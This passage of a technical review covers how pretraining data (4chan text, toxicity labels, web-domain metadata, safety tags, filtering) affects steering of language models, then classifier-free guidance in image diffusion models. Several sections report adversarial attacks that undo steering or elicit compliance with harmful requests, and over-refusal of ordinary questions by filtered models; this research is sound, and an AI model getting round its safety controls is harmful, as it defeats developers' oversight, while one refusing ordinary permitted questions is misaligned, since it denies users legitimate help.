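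Even for facts, the link between frequency and linearity is a correlation. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would mean pretraining models again on altered data. Facts that people write about often may be easier to learn, and they probably appear in a wider range of contexts. A thousand copies of one sentence about France and Paris would give the same count as a thousand different sentences, but the copies might teach the model only to complete that sentence. Merullo and colleagues suspect that how a fact is presented matters little, but they didn't test it. Separating the effects of frequency and variety would require training data that changes one while holding the other fixed.

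## Can pretraining data be chosen or labelled to make later control easier?

In small models, pretraining data can be chosen or labelled to make later control easier. Adding text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made it easier to steer a model away from toxic language, and labelling the text gave people a way to control models at inference. This evidence is stronger than the evidence on facts, because several groups pretrained the same model on different versions of the data. In the most direct test, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text and then steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads.

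### Giving a rare concept more data

Li and colleagues began with a toy model small enough for them to measure how much its concepts overlapped. They trained it on data from three artificial sources, called cyclic Markov chains. Each source repeated the same four symbols in its own order, so one might repeat ABCD and another ACBD. To predict the next symbol, the model had to represent all twelve combinations of source and current symbol. Its activations had only four dimensions, so some of the directions representing these combinations had to overlap.

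The researchers made one source rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times at each level of rarity. As the rare source's share of the data grew, its entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the common sources.

Toxicity is rare in a filtered dataset, much like the rare source in the toy model, so steering away from it might disturb unrelated concepts. But the toy model was far more crowded than a language model. The result shows that frequency can determine which concepts get the cleaner directions when space is short, but not that space is short for toxicity in a real model.

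### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a mix of 4chan posts and C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The 4chan posts made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the data, and the amount of clean C4 text stayed the same. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds. The 4chan text had little effect on general ability, as average accuracy on eight standard tests was 51 or 52 per cent for every mixture, but the models got better at recognising toxic text.

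The researchers then fitted a probe to every attention head, using 8,960 short texts that people had rated for toxicity. In the model with 25 per cent 4chan data, the probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than in the clean model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain is modest, but inference-time intervention uses only the best heads, and the 25 per cent model had more heads with highly accurate probes. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 25 per cent model, although many tokens on both lists are meaningless fragments.

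These tests show that toxicity became easier to read from the activations, but not that it became less entangled with other concepts. The researchers measured that overlap only in the toy model.

To test steering, they shifted 30 attention heads at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains harmless and toxic statements about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. To see how much steering damaged each model, they also measured its loss on ordinary web text. A rise of 0.1 in this loss means the model gives the correct next token about 10 per cent less probability, on a geometric average.

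| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

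Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its Toxigen score was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss.

But the same strength setting had a larger effect on everything in the 10 per cent model, including its loss, which strong steering raised by 0.61, compared with 0.28 in the clean model. Comparing the models at a similar loss is therefore fairer. The closest match is between medium steering of the 10 per cent model, with a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model, with a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 10 per cent model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but had no advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33).

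With lighter steering, the 10 per cent model did better on both collections. It scored 20.09 on Real Toxicity Prompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached 20.41 only at a loss of 2.72. The advantage was larger and more consistent on Toxigen, possibly because the researchers had trained their probes on Toxigen texts. If they also used those texts to choose the heads and directions, the steering would suit that collection best.

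Prompting gives a simpler comparison because it has no strength to adjust. Adding an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content lowered the clean model's Toxigen score from 41.40 to 32.12 and hardly changed its score on Real Toxicity Prompts. In the 10 per cent model, the same instruction lowered the Toxigen score from 49.50 to 29.07 and the Real Toxicity Prompts score from 46.08 to 24.84. That model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic on both collections, with no increase in loss.

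### How much toxic data, and is toxicity the reason?

With steering, toxicity was lowest in the models trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. It was higher in models trained on more, though still below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues do not recommend 10 per cent as a general rule. They chose it because it gave the best results of six mixtures, with only two training runs each, so the best share is uncertain even for this model.

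The runs also differed in length, because the researchers added 4chan text to a fixed amount of clean text, raising the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They compared models trained on an equal number of tokens on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where accuracy ranged from 31.2 to 32.8 per cent, but not on the steering tests. Still, longer training is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the models with 25 per cent 4chan text trained the longest and were harder to steer than those with 10 per cent.

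A more serious concern is that 4chan differs from C4 in many ways besides toxicity. Its posts are short and informal, and people write them to reply to each other. A model trained on such text might represent conversation better, which could make its tone easier to change. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion instead would test this, but the study did not include that comparison. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of pretraining data changed how steerable the model was, but weaker evidence that the toxic content was responsible.

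The toxic data also helped when the researchers trained the models further instead of steering them. After preference tuning, the model pretrained with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 27.45 on Toxigen and the clean one scored 38.86, with losses of 2.73 and 2.71. The gap was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, where the scores were 37.62 and 39.27. With both methods, the benefit levelled off or reversed at 15 to 20 per cent 4chan text.

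Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models by searching for text that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests in the clean model and 38.5 per cent in the 10 per cent model. The gap is 15 requests, so it could be due to chance. Strong steering had also damaged the 10 per cent model more, which may have made it worse at complying with any request.

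### Why labels can help

A model trained on unlabelled text has to work out for itself what kind of text it is reading. In *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this is written as a sum over the possible sources f:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text)

Suppose a certain insult would follow a sentence 0.1 per cent of the time in an encyclopaedia and 5 per cent of the time on a forum. If the model puts a 10 per cent probability on the text coming from the forum, the insult has a probability of 0.59 per cent. A few rude sentences in the prompt might raise the probability of the forum to 60 per cent, and that of the insult to about 3 per cent. If the training data had been labelled by source, a person could set the label to "encyclopaedia", and the model would not have to infer the source from the prompt. The rude sentences could not change the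 label, though they could still have some effect because the prediction also depends on the text.

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a large language model, on text that began with a control code, such as the web address or Reddit forum it came from. Putting the same code at the start of a prompt made the model write in the style of that source. These codes take little work to add because the information comes with the data, but they only allow control over traits that can be identified from the source.

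### Labelling toxicity and preferences

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) labelled training data for toxicity, the property they wanted to control. They cut the data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. In one version, they put a number such as "toxicity: 0.1" before some of the samples, and in another, a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled 90 per cent of the samples that scored 0.5 or more, and many of those that scored below 0.1. In the version with sentences, about two thirds of the data had no label, so the model also learned to work without one.

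At inference, they put the non-toxic label before each prompt and generated 25 continuations. In the version with sentences, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell to 0.14, which was 61 per cent lower than with an ordinary model. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 17 per cent. These figures are averages over two model sizes, 357 million and 1.3 billion weights, and two amounts of data. Most of the benefit came from using the label at inference, since the average reduction in toxicity was 54 percentage points smaller without it. This method can't further lower the toxicity of a filtered model, which has no label to use.

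Li and colleagues compared these labels with their own method in Olmo-1B. The sentence label gave a Toxigen score of 18.99, close to the 16.25 from weak steering of the 10 per cent model. Its score on Real Toxicity Prompts was 30.09, hardly better than that of the clean model with no control. Labels learned in pretraining therefore don't reliably carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to label every sentence or line of code in the training data with a "good" or "bad" marker placed before it. They trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate purposes, which were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information, and to follow a style guide for Python code. To use a model, they started its output with the "good" marker.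 The average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

They also tested whether the labels were needed from the start. They took ordinary models that were 50 or 90 per cent through training and added labels for the rest, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. Models trained with labels throughout also resisted hostile prompts better. After ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks, they revealed about as much personal information as a model with late labels did after one.

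This is a controlled comparison, but it can't separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of their number. A model with labels only in the last tenth of training sees a tenth as many as one with labels throughout. Testing timing alone would require giving two models the same number of labels, spread over the whole of training in one and placed at the end in the other.

### Steering with a web address

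Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, returned to labels that come with the data. For the first 90 per cent of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the domains out for the last 10 per cent, because a model that always had them in training did badly without them. On one test of school science, a model trained without this final phase scored 28.8 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for ordinary pretraining.

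Their main aim was efficiency. A model with 1.6 billion weights performed as well on ten tests as an ordinary one trained on 50 per cent more data. The web addresses could also steer the model. On a test of everyday knowledge, without examples in the prompt, it answered 54.7 per cent of questions correctly with no address, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia website and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan.

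The address doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues invented one for each of their ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying alternatives. Average accuracy rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent in the model trained with web addresses, and from 55.7 to 55.8 in the ordinary model. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to mean much, given a single training run for each model. The Wikipedia address also made the models' freely written text less toxic. The effect was larger in the model trained with addresses, but it also appeared in the ordinary model, which had presumably seen web addresses in its training text.

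Labels don't always help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites experiments in which labels improved predictions only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that it had been unclear how labels affect a model when they are available in training but missing at inference. This matters for control because most users will not supply a label, so a developer has to add one for them or make sure the model behaves acceptably without it.

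### A tag that the model predicts

In the methods so far, a person puts a label before the text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did the reverse, and used the model's own prediction of the label to reject bad text. They inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in harmful training text, equal to 5 per cent of its length, and never in safe text. The model learned to predict the tag wherever the text was harmful. Their decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses that prediction:

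1. Keep several partial responses, and extend each with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended response, ask the model how likely the tag is to come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest probability of the tag.
4. From the rest, keep the responses that the model finds most likely overall, and repeat.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights and measured their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. They measured it after instruction tuning with safety examples and then a little further training on mathematics, because even harmless training can undo safety tuning. The rate was 38.8 per cent with ordinary pretraining. It fell to 20.0 per cent when they rewrote harmful text with added context and included examples of refusals and moral lessons, and to 8.4 per cent when they also used the tags and Safe Beam Search.

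Maini and colleagues also report a rate of about 30 per cent for a model trained on the tags only during instruction tuning, and take this as evidence that tags need to be in the pretraining data. But that model was pretrained on ordinary data, without the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison overstates what early tagging contributes. The fall from 20.0 to 8.4 per cent is a better guide to the combined effect of the tags and the search.

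Some of the same researchers later varied when the tags were introduced. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and added the tags and other safety data at the beginning, after 20 or 60 per cent of training, or not at all. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. Safe Beam Search worked best on ordinary harmful requests when the tags were there from the beginning. A linear probe on the last layer also distinguished safe text from harmful text most accurately in those models.

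With ordinary decoding, by contrast, the base models were safest when the safety data was introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of training. The later start also gave better protection against optimised attacks when Safe Beam Search was on. Early tags therefore made the model easier to control in only some respects.

Sam and colleagues point out that models given safety data earlier also saw more of it. They argue that the amount can't explain their results, because more safety data did not always make a model safer. This is convincing for ordinary decoding, where the models in the middle did best, but less so for Safe Beam Search, where the model with the most tagged text did best on ordinary requests, as it would if only the amount mattered.

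### Hundreds of labels in a separate channel

A toxicity label doesn't help someone who later wants to control formality or optimism, so Castillo and colleagues pretrained a model on 844 labels at once. They took the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They ran it on Google's Gemma 3 4B, discarded hard-to-interpret features and merged similar ones. They then gave each short segment of training text labels for some of the features it contained and some it did not.

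A separate part of the network reads the labels, which are kept out of the text. The part that writes the text can use the result but can't alter it. Castillo and colleagues also joined segments from different documents to make the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, and the labels more useful. The model also learned to predict the next segment's labels, so it can write without a person choosing them. To steer it, the researchers mix the labels for a target concept into the ones it predicts.

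On AxBench, the resulting model, Mancelle-3B, expressed target concepts more strongly than Pythia 2.8B did with steering vectors, prompts or a separate fine-tuning for each concept. Steering vectors came close only at strengths that ruined the text. With prompting, Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B did about as well as Mancelle-3B at expressing the concepts and wrote better responses, but their training used at least 20 times as many tokens.

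The difference was larger when an attacker added text to the prompt to undo the steering. Under an attack that repeatedly rewrote the added text, Mancelle-3B kept 92 per cent of its concept score, while Qwen and SmolLM3, steered by prompting, kept 26 and 19 per cent. A version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in the prompt kept 85 per cent, so later training can provide much of this resistance. However, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of the Pythia model's 47 steered concepts, compared with 2 of 37 in Mancelle-3B.

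These models differ in many ways, so a better test is a smaller pair with about 400 million weights each, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the model with the label channel had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2. The ordinary model's best score was 0.83. This is good evidence that pretraining with the channel caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether the labels or their separation from the text mattered more.

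The protection doesn't extend to the activations. The opposing vectors that Castillo and colleagues added inside the network weakened the steering in Mancelle-3B about as much as in the other models. Labelling also takes a lot of computation at this scale. The researchers labelled 54 billion tokens, which took 5 to 10 per cent of the computing budget, and repeated them almost ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining.

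### The case for filtering

Filtering harmful text out of pretraining data could backfire if a model needs to have seen such text to be controlled well. Maini and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they trained only on the safest part of their data, the attack success rate rose from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. Sam and colleagues likewise found that the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from including bad examples. Its most useful documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and a model trained on filtered data would hardly ever encounter such documents.

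But filtering, unlike these methods, works even when nobody applies a control. The Olmo-1B model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text is less toxic than the clean one only under steering or a suitable prompt. Anyone who downloads its weights can run it without either, and its Toxigen score is then 49.50, compared with 41.40 for the clean model. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering came first or second at avoiding unwanted text, although it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks.

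The case for choosing pretraining data is strongest for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents about biological threats from the data. Their stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those in a later phase. The filtered models knew much less about the topic, with no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore the knowledge. This was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

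Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering a subject out of a model's training data makes the model harder to control on that subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed whole medical documents from the training data for some models, and only the medical words and phrases for others. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

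Models trained without the medical words refused health questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, and refused ordinary questions no more often. Removing the data therefore made this kind of control easier, but the filtering method mattered too. Models trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise a health question by its unfamiliar words, which is enough for it to refuse. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model can't detect it by unfamiliarity and has to learn what makes it toxic. When they tested this idea with probes, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, especially at larger sizes, but were worse at telling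 neurology from infectious disease.

None of these studies tested steering vectors on a model that had a whole subject filtered out of its training data, so the evidence for filtering concerns refusal and resistance to retraining. That evidence favours filtering when a developer wants a model to refuse every question on a subject. A model that should discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease probably needs to have learned about both.

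## What must an image model have learned for classifier-free guidance to work, and how is that lost?

An image model learns to follow prompts from captioned pictures, much as a text model can learn to follow labels in its training data. For classifier-free guidance to work, the difference between the model's predictions with and without a prompt must also mostly reflect the prompt, because guidance exaggerates that difference. Developers usually train the model to predict without a prompt, although guidance can work without this training. Fine-tuning can damage the model's ability to make this prediction, and several kinds of distillation don't train it at all.

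### Condition dropout

An older method, classifier guidance, needed a separate classifier that could recognise objects in noisy images. Ho and Salimans replaced the classifier with a second prediction from the image model itself. They made one change to ordinary diffusion training, which is step 2 below:

1. Take an image and its condition, such as the label "malamute", from the training data.
2. With a fixed probability, usually 10 or 20 per cent, replace the condition with the null condition.
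3. Choose a noise level at random and add that much noise to the image.
4. Have the model predict the noise from the noisy image and the condition.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, and repeat with another image.

When step 2 removes the label, the best the model can do is make a prediction that suits the training images in general, called the unconditional prediction. Separate networks could learn to predict with and without the label, but Ho and Salimans used one because it was simpler.

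### Why the difference between the predictions matters

At a given noise level, the best possible noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the noisy image x. Removing the predicted noise therefore moves the image towards more likely ones. If the model is given a condition, p(x | condition) replaces p(x).

Guidance adds the unconditional prediction, multiplied by 1 − γ, to the conditional one, multiplied by γ. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the result is the right prediction for a distribution proportional to

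p(x)^(1−γ) × p(x | condition)^γ

When γ is above 1, the exponent of p(x) is negative, so guidance favours images that the condition makes much more likely than they would otherwise be. By Bayes' rule, the distribution is also proportional to p(x) × p(condition | x)^γ. A classifier would estimate the second factor, but guidance gets it by comparing two predictions.

Suppose the prompt is "a winter landscape" and there are only two possible pictures, one with snow and one without. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the prompt, and 0.3 and 0.7 without it. At γ = 2, we square the first pair and divide by the second, which gives 0.36 / 0.3 = 1.2 and 0.16 / 0.7 = 0.23. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.84 and 0.16, so guidance raises the chance of snow from 60 to 84 per cent.

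The table shows what happens if the unconditional prediction changes and the conditional one stays at 0.6 and 0.4:

| Unconditional prediction | Snow, no snow | After guidance at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| Uninformative | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69, 0.31 |
| Same as the conditional one | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Wrong about which is more common | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.36, 0.64 |

A poor unconditional prediction weakens guidance, and guidance has no effect if the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same. In the last row, guidance makes snow less likely than the prompt alone would.

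The formula describes one noise level at a time. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) points out that finished images don't follow it exactly. This is because adding noise to the product of two distributions gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying them.

### How much dropout does a model need?

Ho and Salimans trained three models on small ImageNet pictures, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They measured image quality in two ways. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the generated objects confidently and the images cover many classes. Stronger guidance generally raised the Inception Score, but beyond a small amount it also worsened the FID.

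The models with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 did about equally well, and both achieved better combinations of the two scores than the 0.5 model. For example, the 0.1 model at γ = 1.6 and the 0.5 model at γ = 2 both had an Inception Score of 131.1, but the 0.1 model had a better FID (7.19, compared with 9.13). Comparing FIDs at the same guidance scale would have suggested the opposite, because the same scale had a weaker effect on the 0.5 model. At γ = 2, the FID was 12.6 for the 0.1 model and 9.13 for the 0.5 model.

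Ho and Salimans concluded that a model needs to devote only a small part of its capacity to the unconditional task. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of the unconditional prediction's quality, because dropout also affected the conditional prediction. All three models trained for 400,000 steps, so the model with a dropout rate of 0.5 saw only about 56 per cent as many examples with conditions as the model with a rate of 0.1. Its FID was worse even without guidance, at 2.21 compared with 1.80.

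### Guidance without dropout

Classifier-free guidance does not require condition dropout. *No Training, No Problem* (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024) replaces the null condition with a random one, such as the label of another class. In this method, called independent condition guidance, the model makes one prediction for the real prompt and one for the random condition, and the usual formula combines them.

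Sadat and colleagues justify this by noting that a condition chosen independently of the image contains no information about it, so it should not change the prediction. This is only approximately true of a trained model, whose prediction still shifts toward a teapot when it gets the label "teapot". They acknowledge that the random condition and the null condition can give different predictions. The approximation is best at high noise levels, where the image reveals little about its own label.

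Extending the snow example shows why an approximate unconditional prediction can be enough. Suppose there are four equally common prompts. One gives snow a probability of 0.6 and the other three give it 0.2, so the average is 0.3, as before. If we guide the first prompt with one of the others in place of the null condition, we get 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8 for snow and 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2 for no snow, or 90 per cent snow after normalizing. The true unconditional prediction gives 84 per cent, so the approximation overshoots but moves the probability in the same direction. Guidance has no effect only if the replacement prompt happens to be the same as the first.

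Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, had an FID of 20.13 when guided with the null condition and 20.05 with a random one. Stable Diffusion was trained with condition dropout, so EDM2-XS, an ImageNet model trained without it, is a better test. Its FID was 3.35 when guided with a random condition and 3.36 with a separate unconditional model.

Sadat and colleagues also trained one image model with 10 per cent dropout and another without any, and guided the second with random conditions. The model without dropout had the lower FID at every checkpoint. It needed about 30 per cent less training to reach a given quality, and its FID was about 20 per cent lower after the same number of steps. This shows that a model doesn't need explicit training on an empty prompt. It still has to respond differently to different prompts, because guidance works by exaggerating that difference.

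### How fine-tuning spoils the unconditional prediction

Developers often fine-tune a general image model for a new kind of condition. Zero-1-to-3, for example, takes a photo of an object and shows the object from another angle. Versatile Diffusion can make variations of a picture. Both descend from Stable Diffusion 1.4 through several rounds of fine-tuning.

Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, found that such models make much worse pictures without a condition than the model they came from. On 5,000 unconditional images from each model, the Inception Score was 14.1 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 9.1 for Zero-1-to-3 and 2.7 for Versatile Diffusion. A lower score can reflect less variety rather than lower quality, and a model fine-tuned on single objects should produce less varied pictures.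 But the researchers also saw that the images had lost detail and often made little sense.

They suggest that the cause is too little training on the unconditional task. With a dropout rate of 5 to 20 per cent, few fine-tuning examples are used for this task, although it is harder because the model has to cover every kind of image at once. The same weights also have to learn the new condition.

Their repair takes the conditional prediction from the fine-tuned model and the unconditional prediction from another model, then combines them with the usual formula. It requires no training. They scored Zero-1-to-3 with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, by comparing its pictures with the true view. Lower is better for both measures in the table:

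| Source of the unconditional prediction | Zero-1-to-3, LPIPS | Versatile Diffusion, FID |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model | 0.182 | 8.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.163 | 6.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.158 | 7.80 |
| PixArt-α | 0.169 | 6.29 |

The conditional prediction came from the same fine-tuned weights in every row, so the unconditional prediction must account for the differences. The model that supplies the unconditional prediction doesn't have to be an ancestor of the fine-tuned model. PixArt-α gave the best result for Versatile Diffusion, although it has a different architecture.

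The borrowed prediction also made guidance work over a wider range of strengths. Raising Versatile Diffusion's guidance scale from 2.5 to 7.5 increased its FID on a smaller sample from 37.96 to 44.80. With the prediction from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same change increased FID only from 35.67 to 36.07.

How much Zero-1-to-3 benefits depends on the guidance scale γ, which is 5 in the table. The original model scored 0.170 at γ = 4. Compared with that score, Stable Diffusion 2.1's 0.161 was only a small improvement, and PixArt-α made no real difference.

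Better unconditional predictions may be only part of the explanation. Stable Diffusion's unconditional prediction covers all kinds of images from the web, while the correct one for Zero-1-to-3 would cover only the kind of images it saw in fine-tuning. Guidance that uses Stable Diffusion's prediction therefore pushes the output towards the fine-tuning data as well as the condition, which could also improve the scores.

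Phunyaphibarn and colleagues fine-tuned one ImageNet model on three datasets. Borrowing the original model's unconditional prediction improved the FID from 17.12 to 14.51 on a dataset of scenes and from 18.31 to 17.67 on a dataset of food. It did not help on Caltech101, a set of 9,145 pictures of objects, where the FID went from 24.05 to 24.15. All three models trained for 20,000 steps of 64 images with 10 per cent dropout, which gives about 128,000 unconditional examples. This amounts to 14 passes through Caltech101 but little more than one through either of the other datasets. The results fit the explanation that the unconditional prediction gets worse when it is trained on too few passes through the data, although the gain was much smaller on food than on scenes and the food dataset is only slightly smaller.

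The repair also helps less with models that use adapters, which add new parts to a model without retraining all of it, because adapters do less damage to the unconditional prediction. The repair's main drawback is that it requires a second model in memory, which raised Zero-1-to-3's memory use from about 5 to 10 gigabytes.

### When a worse prediction helps

A bad unconditional prediction harms classifier-free guidance, but autoguidance, a method by Karras and colleagues, uses a bad prediction on purpose. It replaces the unconditional prediction with one from an under-trained version of the same model. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues contrast this with their own repair. In autoguidance, both versions of the model get the same condition, so the difference between their predictions reflects quality and not the prompt.

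Suppose the correct value of one pixel is 10, the main model predicts 9 and the under-trained model predicts 7. With γ = 1.5, guidance gives 7 + 1.5 × (9 − 7) = 10, which removes the error. This works because both models err in the same direction and the weaker one errs more. If the weaker model had predicted 12, guidance would give 12 + 1.5 × (9 − 12) = 7.5, which is further from 10 than the main model's prediction. Karras and colleagues found that some ways of weakening a model do make the images worse.

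An early checkpoint from the same training run is a natural source for the prediction to subtract, because it has probably learned the same things less well. Fine-tuning can damage the unconditional prediction in ways that have little to do with the errors in the conditional one, and subtracting the damaged prediction then adds new errors.

Sadat and colleagues get a similar benefit by giving the model a slightly wrong value for the noise level, which makes its prediction worse, and then guiding away from that prediction. This lowered the FID of an ImageNet model run without labels from 48.67 to 29.03. The gain can't come from following a condition more closely, because the model had none. Some of the improvement from ordinary guidance may also come from avoiding the model's typical errors.

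### Distillation can put guidance into the weights

Guidance requires two predictions at every denoising step, and an ordinary image model may take dozens of steps. Distillation can reduce both costs. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, did it in two stages:

1. Train a student model to match the teacher's guided prediction in one go. The student receives the guidance scale as an input, and training covers a range of scales.
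2. Train a new student to do two of the first student's steps in one. Repeat this, halving the number of steps each time.

Distillation doesn't have to remove the user's control over the guidance scale, γ. On small ImageNet pictures, raising γ from 1 to 5 increased a four-step student's Inception Score from 47 to 207. The teacher's score rose from 45 to 225, but the teacher needed 1,024 steps with two predictions each.

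Many later few-step models give the user no such choice. According to *IB-Flow* (2026), the teacher's guidance is the main driver of few-step distillation, and existing methods fix its scale throughout, so the developer chooses the scale instead of the user. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) compares students of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium that differ only in the guidance scale used to build their first-step training target. As the scale rose from 1 to 10, the students' diversity score fell from 0.313 to 0.287, while their prompt-match score rose slightly, from 0.338 to 0.341. None of the students used guidance at inference, so the trade-off came entirely from training.

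A model can also learn guided predictions without a teacher. Tang and colleagues add the scaled difference between the model's own conditional and unconditional predictions to its training target. One ImageNet model had an FID of 9.62 without guidance, 2.27 with ordinary guidance, and 2.03 with their method, which uses one prediction per step. They also describe a version that takes the guidance scale as an input. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) includes a similar option that builds part of the guidance into the student before inference, but the researchers turned it off for one teacher because it was hard to tune.

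Some students keep separate conditional and unconditional predictions but may still be wrong at guidance scales not used in training. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (2026) explains that errors in the two predictions can cancel at the training scale. Suppose the teacher's conditional and unconditional predictions are 4 and 2, and training uses γ = 3. The guided prediction is 2 + 3 × (4 − 2) = 8. A student that predicts 5 and 3.5 gets the same result, because 3.5 + 3 × (5 − 3.5) = 8. But at γ = 5, the teacher gives 12 and the student 11, and without guidance (γ = 1), the teacher gives 4 and the student 5.

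### Why few-step models break under guidance

If a student's ordinary prediction already contains guidance, applying guidance again multiplies the two strengths. For example, if training used γ = 4 and left the unconditional prediction unchanged, a user who chooses γ = 3 gets an effective scale of 12, which is strong enough to ruin most images.

*Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem caused by taking few steps. In an ordinary model, each step changes the picture only a little, so the two predictions stay similar and later steps can correct mistakes. A few-step model produces almost the whole picture at once, and the two predictions may show quite different scenes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel might be part of a dark tree at 0.2 in one prediction and part of a bright sky at 0.9 in the other. Guidance at γ = 3 then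 gives 0.9 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.2, which is below the minimum brightness.

The damage is easy to see with negative prompts, which replace the null condition with a description of something the user doesn't want. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape, with "lake" as the negative prompt, using four steps and a guidance scale of 2.8. The image still contained a lake, and the trees had garish colours.

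Some distilled models tolerate guidance better than others. *FastFace* (Karpukhin, Kuznetsov et al., 2025) tested four distilled versions of SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, at four steps each. Only one version, LCM, tolerated ordinary guidance, at scales between 1 and 2. Strong guidance in the first step ruined the whole picture, while in the last step it caused local flaws. *FastFace* therefore guided only the middle steps and rescaled the result to keep its values from spreading too far. This made guidance usable for putting a particular person's face into pictures in different styles.

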